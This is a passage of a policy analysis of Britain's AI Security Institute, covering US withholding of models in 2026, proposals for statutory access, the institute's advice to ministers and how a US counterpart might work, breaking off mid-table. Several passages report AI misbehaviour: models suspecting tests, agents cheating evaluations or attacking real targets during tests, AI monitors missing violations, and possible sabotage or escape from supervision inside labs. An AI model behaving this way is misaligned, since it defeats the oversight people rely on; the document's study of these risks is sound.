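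Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the American government to extend access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week, so it had not lost access to all new American models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

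On 24 September Politico reported that the decision might not have been Anthropic's alone. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. President Trump had met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations two days before the story appeared, but neither government said the two had discussed the matter.

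An American official gave Politico two reasons. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this aim. The official added that these were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

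The security argument is reasonable for a model such as Mythos 5.1. If the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, American agencies would want to fix their own systems before more people have it. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, and a delay leaves them with less time to prepare.

The argument is weaker for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had asked the companies to withhold these too. Once a model is on general sale, keeping it from an ally's testers does little to protect American networks, because hostile users can buy it too. The main thing left to protect would be the version without safeguards.

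It is also doubtful that the policy had applied to every new model. American agencies may have finished with Mythos Preview in April and Astra in September before AISI received them. If they had not, the official was describing a newer or less consistent rule.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Neither report gave the administration's reason for the change.

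Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The request must have come before the first story, and if it was the reason AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. The reversal allowed companies to share models with AISI again but did not require them to.

### Whether intelligence ties secure access

Supporters of AISI's mixed design could argue that companies trust it with unreleased models because it has security-cleared staff and works with GCHQ. Testers who know how real attackers work are more useful to a company. There is some evidence for this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they valued government testers' national security expertise, and the think tank CEPA says national institutes have access to security information the companies lack.

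But other bodies get early access without such ties. METR, a private non-profit, was among the outside testers of GPT-5, who received early versions as well as release candidates. Two AISI teams that handle sensitive company information, Model Transparency and the Misuse Red Team, hire people without a security clearance. Companies care about screening but don't seem to insist on state vetting.

Britain received Mythos Preview in April, but Australia and Canada did not, although both have AI safety institutes and belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States. Intelligence ties therefore don't explain the difference either. The likelier explanation is that AISI is larger and more experienced, and had already found serious flaws for Anthropic to fix.

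These ties also did not prevent the interruption. AISI's access changed between April and September, although its relationship with GCHQ presumably stayed much the same. Clearance shows that the British government trusts a person with British secrets, but it places no obligation on the White House, which treated AISI as a foreign body that could wait. Officials may have used intelligence channels to get the decision reversed, but there is no public evidence that they did.

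The July incident might also have made the Americans more cautious, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI disclosed the incident. But neither Anthropic nor the White House gave this as a reason, and both companies had disclosed similar failures of their own. AISI described its improved security on 1 October, ten days before news of the reversal, though the timing could be a coincidence.

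### The models nobody offers

Even with full American cooperation, AISI sees only what companies choose to show it. Developers have stronger models than the ones they have released, but pre-deployment tests usually happen because a company is planning a launch. If a company uses a model only for its own research, it may never send that model to AISI. A company also chooses which version to send and when, so the model AISI tests may differ from the one the company releases.

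This matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Criminals can't easily use a model that its developer keeps private, but the model could still sabotage research or escape supervision inside the company. The AI Security Institute warned after the July incident that harm could arise when capable agents work in internal research settings.

AISI can partly avoid the problem by testing the monitors that AI companies use internally, which a company can allow without handing over its strongest model. AISI published early lessons from attacking such monitors in July 2026. But a monitor that catches today's models may not catch a stronger one, and only the company would know that the stronger model existed.

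### Whether the law should require access

If the law required developers to submit frontier models for testing, they could not withdraw access because they disliked AISI's findings, and AISI would have less reason to keep them happy. All developers would face the same delay from testing, so none would lose ground to a less cooperative rival. Ministers have considered such a law, but the bill has been delayed.

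A legal duty to submit models for testing would be hard to enforce on the most important developers because they are American. Parliament could most easily do it by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. In September this would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to US organisations. It might have helped with Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models, because the White House had made only a request, and a British legal obligation would have given the companies a good reason to refuse. If Washington had instead issued an export order, as it did in June, the companies would almost certainly have obeyed it and delayed the British launch, leaving both British users and AISI without the models.

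The American process is formally voluntary, but companies have reason to comply because the government can restrict their exports. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that the June executive order strengthens the government's claim to assess a model before anyone else. Britain has less leverage. It can offer good testers and access to a medium-sized market.

A statute might also give AISI shallower access than it has had voluntarily. Parliament could require a company to supply a model, even one without safeguards. It would be much harder to require what OpenAI provided in 2025, including regular meetings with its engineers and configurations built around AISI's latest results. A company that resented the law could provide only the minimum required and have its lawyers answer AISI's questions.

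The European Union's experience shows how hard it is to define the right amount of access. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". But Hurel and colleagues note that the code doesn't define appropriate access, so companies and evaluators still have to negotiate it.

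CEPA also objects that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government developed its own standards. If ten countries each insisted on two weeks of exclusive access to a model, one after another, they would delay its launch by 20 weeks. Governments could avoid much of this delay by testing at the same time or accepting one another's results.

The best option is probably a narrow legal duty combined with voluntary cooperation. Before selling a frontier model in Britain, a developer would have to notify AISI and provide a version without safeguards for a fixed period. Deeper access would remain voluntary. To cover models used only inside companies, the law could also require developers to report their most capable internal systems. Britain could enforce this only against companies with substantial operations there, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

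This would protect AISI better against a company changing its mind than against Washington doing so. Britain would need a firmer promise from the American government to guard against a change in Washington. The 2024 agreement already provided for sharing access to models, but it was between two testing bodies, and the request in September came from the White House.

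## Advising ministers from inside a government department

Because AISI can't order an AI company to do anything, it has to convince ministers when a developer disagrees with its findings or when a problem is bigger than one company.

### How findings reach ministers

Until July 2026 AISI's directors worked under ministers in DSIT. Narayan, who spoke for the government on AI, was a junior minister there, so an important finding would normally have gone through the secretary of state before it reached the Cabinet. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which Onwurah sent him in September, notes that he became Minister for Artificial Intelligence and began attending Cabinet after DSIT's break-up. He holds the post in both the Cabinet Office, which now houses AISI, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He can therefore raise AISI's findings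 at Cabinet himself.

AISI's findings can also reach ministers through the security agencies. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform policy and contribute to its daily dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries. The NCSC could pass a finding about hacking to ministers through GCHQ and add its own judgement of how serious the finding was. Alignment findings probably lack this second source of support, since no British intelligence agency is publicly known to specialise in the subject, and they depend more on AISI's own standing.

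Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a minister telling the House of Lords that the government took the advice from AISI's research "very seriously". In the same answer, the minister repeated the policy that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use. Under this policy, for example, a medical regulator oversees AI in medicine and a financial regulator oversees AI in banking. Neither regulator would be likely to notice a model sabotaging research inside the company that built it.

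### Jade Leung's two jobs

For a time, AISI also had a much more direct route to the Prime Minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was the Prime Minister's AI adviser, first under Keir Starmer and then under Burnham. She could report a worrying test result without waiting for a paper to pass through several layers of officials, and she understood the result well enough to answer questions about it. In May 2026 she told The New York Times that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night.

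The arrangement also had drawbacks. If the Prime Minister had wanted advice on whether AISI was exaggerating a danger, or whether it deserved more money or legal powers, Leung would have been judging her own institute. There is no public evidence that she handled this badly. Her work for the Prime Minister also went well beyond safety. When she left, Narayan credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. So she was helping to attract AI investment while helping to run the body that tested AI companies' products.

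The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that Leung would give up both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a separate body from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. The Cabinet Office did not explain how the new Taskforce and AISI would work together. Leung also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new AI adviser "in due course", which suggests that the link between AISI and Downing Street had depended heavily on Leung.

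Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked Narayan whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him withdraw from particular decisions. ARIA and Anthropic are both partners in AISI's Alignment Project.

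### The advisory board

AISI inherited an external advisory board from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its members in 2023 included Clifford, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the head of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. This gave the institute's leaders direct contact with senior people in both public AI research and national security. The board could not overrule ministers or publish findings they wanted to withhold. It is unclear how active it has been since then, or whether it still has the same members.

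### The letter to the Prime Minister

The best public example of AISI's advice is the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. The next day, Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and his office published all four pages that afternoon.

The two directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), give much of their evidence:

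| Subject | Finding | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led work at Anthropic | AI led 26 per cent of research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February | Anthropic |
| Agents at OpenAI | For each day a researcher works, agents do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year | OpenAI |
| Speed of progress | Models are improving about twice as fast as they did before | METR |
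| Human checks at Anthropic | People read about 50 of some 100,000 transcripts flagged by automated monitoring | Presumably Anthropic |
| Test awareness | GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85 per cent of runs | AISI |
| AI as a monitor | GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of known violations, or 51 per cent when it could see the other model's reasoning | AISI |

The first three findings suggest that AI development is speeding up because AI does more of it. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The other findings concern oversight. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its internal platform, far too many for people to supervise directly, so it relies on automated monitors to flag transcripts for review. People read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and they would not see any violations that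 the monitors miss.

The last finding in the table is the most surprising, because a model's written reasoning usually helps to reveal misbehaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra may instead have accepted the other model's excuses. If so, companies can't assume that more information will make an AI monitor more reliable.

De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than the means to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The figures show rapid automation and weak checks in 2026, but not how much the checks could improve if companies put more effort into them.

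None of the reported evidence appears to be classified. Much of it came from the companies, and AISI's own contribution was mostly the kind of test result it already publishes. This presumably made it easier to release the letter in a day. Ministers may also have received a secret assessment, but there is no public sign of one.

### What the government did

Press accounts of the letter describe a warning and mention no request for money or legal powers. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, so he had probably already heard AISI's main conclusions. The letter put them in a form he could quote.

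Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact and wants the G20 countries to adopt while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. He proposed four principles:

- People must be able to control AI systems and intervene at every level.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Outside experts must verify what developers claim.
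- AI should serve the public, for instance through science and medicine.

Faisal also reported that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and offer AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

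The response was quick, given that the letter was dated on a Sunday. But the measures were diplomatic and organisational, and none immediately changed what a developer could do. If AI is doubling the speed of progress, a year of negotiation before the summit would allow about as much progress as two years at the old rate.

Burnham also received most of the publicity. Woollacott's (2026) headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, attributed the warning to the Prime Minister, although it had come from his officials. Linking the warning to him helps AISI if it makes other governments pay attention, but it also ties the institute's technical judgement to one politician's plans.

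### Influencing developers without binding rules

Seven weeks before the letter, AISI had tried to influence developers more directly. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), which set out the technical practices and controls it thought developers most urgently needed. AISI argued that recent progress had outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during model development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the document as guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate models.

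AISI presented the work as part of Burnham's commitment, made at the United Nations on 22 September, to develop principles and standards for the most capable systems. But it stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It planned to work with them and others to establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. Governments could eventually refer to those standards in law, and large customers could write them into contracts.

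AISI can revise its advice in weeks, whereas Parliament might take years to pass a law, and American companies can adopt the practices it recommends without anyone settling which country has jurisdiction. However, a developer that finds a practice slow or expensive can ignore it, especially if it thinks its rivals will do the same. Developers know things about their own systems that officials do not, but if they help to write the standards, they may favour what they already do.

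Standards also can't require a solution that nobody has found. A standard could recommend that companies monitor their agents, protect their models from theft and report incidents. But AISI's directors wrote in November that there is no known way to ensure that a model does what its developers intend. If they are right, following every recommended practice would reduce the danger without removing it.

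### How independent AISI can be

AISI's staff are civil servants who serve ministers, and ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain. In June 2026, a minister answering questions in the House of Lords about AI and national security mentioned AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The minister then immediately described £1.6 billion of government investment in AI, made up of £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan.

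Ministers reply that the two aims support each other. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told a committee that Britain could benefit from AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it. That is often true, but the aims conflict when a finding by AISI would delay a popular product or embarrass a company that is choosing where to build a data centre. A minister who wants the investment then has a reason to keep the finding quiet or describe it mildly, as the government did in its press release about the Trends Report.

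The government also controls what AISI releases. Burnham's office published the November letter on the day he wanted to use it, and the letter supported the international agreement he was proposing. If the directors had instead written that a government plan to use AI agents in the benefits system was unsafe, ministers could have kept the letter private, because the Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for the development of government policy. The letter's publication is therefore weak evidence that ministers would publish a warning that undermined their own plans.

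Civil servants have some protection because their code requires them to give ministers honest advice based on evidence, even when it is unwelcome. The code doesn't entitle them to make that advice public, and when they appear before a parliamentary committee, they speak on behalf of their ministers.

AISI has also been slow to meet MPs. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September 2026, Byrne complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. It appeared on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The same day, MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees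 who had left over safety concerns, and from representatives of four AI companies. AISI was dealing with the July testing incident that summer, which may explain the delay. But because some of its work is secret, AISI needs to be readily available to the people who check on it.

Defenders of the arrangement would reply that independent experts often give good advice that nobody in government reads. AISI's directors could write to the Prime Minister on a Sunday and have him repeat their conclusion to Parliament on Monday, which a university or charity could hardly expect. Officials inside government can also help shape a policy before ministers publicly commit to it.

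This is a strong argument for keeping AISI close to ministers, but not for letting them control what AISI publishes. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, yet the law protects the independence of its investigations and it publishes its own reports. AISI could have similar protection for its unclassified findings, with a separate procedure for secrets.

### Proposals for a statutory role

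The current government once intended to give AISI a basis in law. Ministers promised this when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned bill would also have made AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The bill would have turned companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal obligations.

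By 2025, ministers had become evasive about statutory powers for AISI. Asked about them in July, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, repeated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use in a written answer, *AI Security Institute*. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same reply in October, in another answer titled *AI Security Institute*, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. In December, an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) regretted that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament and called for a stronger statutory remit for AISI.

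The pressure increased in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked real targets during tests. Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, the political magazine The House asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the magazine's reporter Ros Taylor (2026) credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

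*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the most detailed proposals. The committee, on which the governing party has a majority, praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The missing measures include legal access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on AI used inside companies, protection for whistleblowers and a power to halt a release. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

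Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different expansion of AISI's role. They think it could be an honest broker between countries on technical questions because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. They also want it to help grow Britain's AI assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That could make the independence problem worse, because AISI would be promoting an industry while also reporting on AI's risks.

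These proposals would solve different problems. Arm's-length status would protect AISI from ministers' influence but give it no power over companies. Regulatory powers would let it compel companies, but if it stayed inside a department, ministers could still influence how it used those powers. Such powers might also make developers less open with AISI.

The committee argued that government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. On that reasoning, AISI could supply the evidence and publish what it safely can, while ministers set the limits and a separate regulator enforces them. Parliament could also require ministers to respond publicly to AISI's main warnings within a fixed time, as they already must to the annual progress reports of the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser on emissions.

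## Which parts could be copied in a US cleared alignment body

No known US government body employs cleared alignment researchers alongside colleagues who work in the open. The US does have a small civilian testing centre, an intelligence agency with growing authority over frontier models, and national laboratories that have done both secret and open science for decades. It also has most of the leading AI companies, so an American version of AISI would start with some advantages that Britain lacks.

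### CAISI and the agencies around it

AISI's American counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into CAISI. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but "CAISI" is still common, even on its own website.

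NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre is industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome. The list does not mention alignment or loss of control, though CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

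CAISI gets $10 million a year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

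CAISI still publishes some general guidance. By early December, NIST was inviting comments on a CAISI draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and CAISI had issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But such guidance is much less likely to embarrass a company than a report on a named model.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from AISI.

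Other agencies do the classified testing. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American equivalent of GCHQ, uses a classified benchmark of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST's only role under the order is to be consulted by other agencies, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. Constantin reported that by July the White House was also approving the lists of organisations allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cyber models, under a programme called Gold Eagle.

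CAISI has a link to the security agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024, while it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's members came from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and included the NSA and several national laboratories. TRAINS is the nearest American equivalent to AISI's partnerships with the NCSC and Dstl, but it was set up to test for dangerous abilities, not to do alignment research.

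Alignment appears in American security policy under other names. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told agencies to prioritise research on "steerability" and "controllability". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct the system. These definitions are close to what AISI calls alignment and control, although the memorandum is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster.

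Security agencies have good reasons to care about alignment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that misalignment can arise from ordinary training, without enemy tampering, and may get worse as systems become more capable. It also says that many of the tools that can detect a misaligned model can detect one that an enemy has compromised. That overlap is probably the best American argument for putting alignment researchers and cleared security specialists in the same organisation.

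### Part-time scientists and a planned reserve

The US government already gets classified advice from people it could not hire full-time. One source is JASON, a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, that dates from 1960. Its members hold clearances, keep their academic jobs and spend several weeks each summer on questions that agencies pay them to study. They choose new members themselves, which gives them some independence from their sponsors. Many of their reports are secret, but some are public, including a 2017 study of AI done for the Defense Department.

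A group like JASON would suit some alignment questions. It could spend a summer deciding whether a classified sabotage test was any good, and its members could be blunt because they would have other jobs to return to. But it would have no permanent laboratory, and a model it studied in July could be obsolete by the following summer. AISI published findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement, which a panel of busy professors would struggle to do.

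Trump's memorandum proposed a faster-responding option, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. It told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, to begin setting up the reserve within 120 days, or by about the start of October. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and expected difficulties with clearance times, intellectual property and private-sector pay.

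The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) already made a detailed case for such a reserve. Its members would be cleared in advance, train together regularly, and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The government could then call them up within days if, for example, an AI agent escaped its controls and spread across networks. The reserve would be valuable in an emergency like AISI's testing incident of July 2026, but it would not produce much alignment research because its members would spend most of the year working for someone else.

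### Proposals for a permanent body

The proposal closest to AISI is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which a fellow at the think tank wrote while CAISI still had its 2025 name. It would expand the centre into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, who would test models, assess emergencies for the president, and carry out and fund research on alignment and control. It would cost an estimated $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. AISI's planned £60 million a year, about $80 million at The New York Times' exchange rate, is near the bottom of the annual range.

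Much of the setup cost would be for secure computing. The government has to hold a copy of a model's weights to examine them, and that copy would be a target for theft. The proposal therefore includes a facility with no outside connection, built to withstand attacks by foreign states. The facility could be fairly small. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips for this kind of work, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. The facility would let the centre study models more deeply than AISI is publicly known to have done.

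The memo does not specify which staff would need clearance. Its request for "Exceptional American Talent" suggests that the author expected to hire mostly citizens.

Others would go further. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to establish a US AI Security Institute as an independent agency with regulatory powers. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes government-owned data centres, cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to collaborate on alignment, and test facilities that academics could use. This plan combines closed and open work to some extent, but it depends on compelling companies to take part, which AISI has never been able to do.

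The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a narrower proposal for checking secret work. It suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards used in frontier AI evaluation, including the classified benchmark. These centres, such as RAND and MITRE, work mainly for government but are not part of it. They already employ many cleared scientists, so they could look for errors that the public cannot find. AISI has no publicly known equivalent for its secret findings.

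### The British parts in American conditions

The following ratings are judgements about how much an American government would have to change to get the same result:

| Part of the British arrangement | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed vetting | Possible with changes | Non-citizens can't hold US clearances or most civil service jobs |
| Agency partners | Possible with changes | The expertise exists but is spread across more agencies |
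| Open research | Easy to copy | There is no legal obstacle, though CAISI's recent record is poor |
| Grants | Easy to copy | The government already funds research at universities and non-profits |
| Access to unreleased models | Easy to copy | The main developers are American |
| Direct advice | Dependent on British conditions | AISI's advisers are permanent civil servants |

**Mixed vetting.** British vetting depends heavily on how long an applicant has lived in the country. In the US, non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from DCSA, the agency that vets most federal staff and contractors. Clara, the invented Brazilian who could apply for the highest British clearance after 12 years in Britain, would have to become an American citizen before she could qualify for a US clearance.

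As a limited exception, a non-citizen working for a contractor can receive a Limited Access Authorization, which covers one project up to the Secret level and ends with it. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that the person must have a rare or urgently needed skill, and that the government generally must show that no cleared person is available. The holder also can't see secrets shared by another government unless that government agrees in writing. So if AISI shared a secret finding with the US government, even the non-citizen best qualified to understand it might need Britain's permission to read it.

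Unlike AISI, an American body would also have trouble employing foreigners for uncleared work. A 1976 executive order reserves most US civil service jobs for citizens, and Congress restricts the use of federal money to pay others. A body based at a national laboratory could get round this, because contractors run most of the laboratories and employ their staff. Lawrence Livermore, for example, designs nuclear weapons and publishes open science, using badges and separate areas to keep the two apart. Congress has restricted access to the weapons laboratories for citizens of China and a few other countries, which would exclude some good AI researchers. A university or non-profit could hire them instead.

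Vetting would be slow even for citizens. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Agencies apply different standards to past drug use, which may deter people from places such as Silicon Valley. They can also be slow to accept one another's clearances, so an official who changes agencies can wait weeks or months. Interim clearances help, but some agencies restrict people who hold them so heavily that they can do little useful work.

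Federal pay would make recruitment harder still. Technical staff at AISI ordinarily earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. US agencies could pay outside experts and consultants at most about $163,000 in 2025, and these hires can't do the work of regular employees. Universities and non-profits can instead lend staff to the government for up to two years, extendable once by up to two more, and continue to pay them. Companies can't use this scheme, so it excludes most people with recent experience of building frontier models.

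Another obstacle is that many AI researchers own shares in their employers, and federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that would directly affect their own financial interests. Britain has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined AISI, and described the choice to The New York Times as "expensive".

**Agency partners.** GCHQ can give AISI both intelligence about hackers and advice on defending against them. The United States divides this work among the NSA, which protects military and classified networks; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones; and the FBI, which investigates intrusions. According to Horizon, CISA lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026. Knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is concentrated in the Energy Department's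 weapons laboratories, which also have classified facilities.

An American body would therefore probably have access to better expertise than AISI has, but it would need more agreements to get it. It would also have to work more closely with the armed forces, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the NSA's director commands the military's cyber operations. GCHQ is a civilian agency that answers to the Foreign Secretary.

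**Open research.** Nothing in American law prevents a federal body from publishing alignment theory or giving away software like Inspect. A 1985 presidential directive made it policy to keep basic research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify results the government needs to control. But officials can also choose not to publish. CAISI's reports on particular models stopped even though its job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so secrecy rules are probably not the whole explanation.

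Grants are the easiest part to copy. American agencies have funded university research for generations, and a grant can pay for work by people who could never get a clearance, as the Alignment Project does. The Commerce Department lacks the power to make "other transactions", flexible research agreements that let the defence, energy and homeland security departments avoid normal purchasing rules, but ordinary grants would be enough for most alignment research. The Federation of American Scientists has argued for federal funding for this research because companies are likely to underinvest in experimental work with no immediate commercial use.

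**Access to unreleased models.** An American body would be in a much stronger position than AISI. CAISI already has agreements with the main developers, which operate under American law. No foreign government could interrupt CAISI's access as the US government interrupted AISI's for 17 days or more. Access would still depend, at least formally, on the companies' consent.

The main difficulty would be sharing technology among the body's own staff. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, unless they are a permanent resident. Stan reported that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that could stop an uncleared researcher from working on a model even if nothing about the model was classified.

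**Direct advice.** Closeness to the president is not hard to arrange, and CAISI's officials may soon have it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would by law make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put urgent warnings in the daily intelligence briefing. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that White House control could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

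British ministers have similar control over AISI, but their advisers are civil servants, who normally keep their jobs when the government changes. American presidents appoint their own people to a much larger number of senior posts. A CAISI director who can be removed within days has a strong reason to be cautious about reporting bad news. Congress could give the director a fixed term, although the president might still ignore the director's advice or challenge the law in court.

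### An invented team of 40

Suppose the government has chosen 40 alignment researchers to recruit. Sixteen are not American citizens (six are permanent residents and ten have temporary visas). Of the 24 citizens, four would fail the vetting or refuse it. If each person costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the team would cost $10 million a year before computing costs, the same as CAISI's entire annual budget.

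An all-cleared body, in which everyone must be able to see secret material, loses the 16 non-citizens and the four citizens, leaving 20 people. In a mixed body, ten of those 20 form a cleared core. The other ten join the 20 recruits an all-cleared body would lose, in an open research wing of 30. A university, non-profit or national laboratory employs the non-citizens.

| Work | All-cleared body | Cleared core | Open wing |
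|---|---|---|---|
| Reading intelligence about foreign hackers | 20 people | 10 | 0 |
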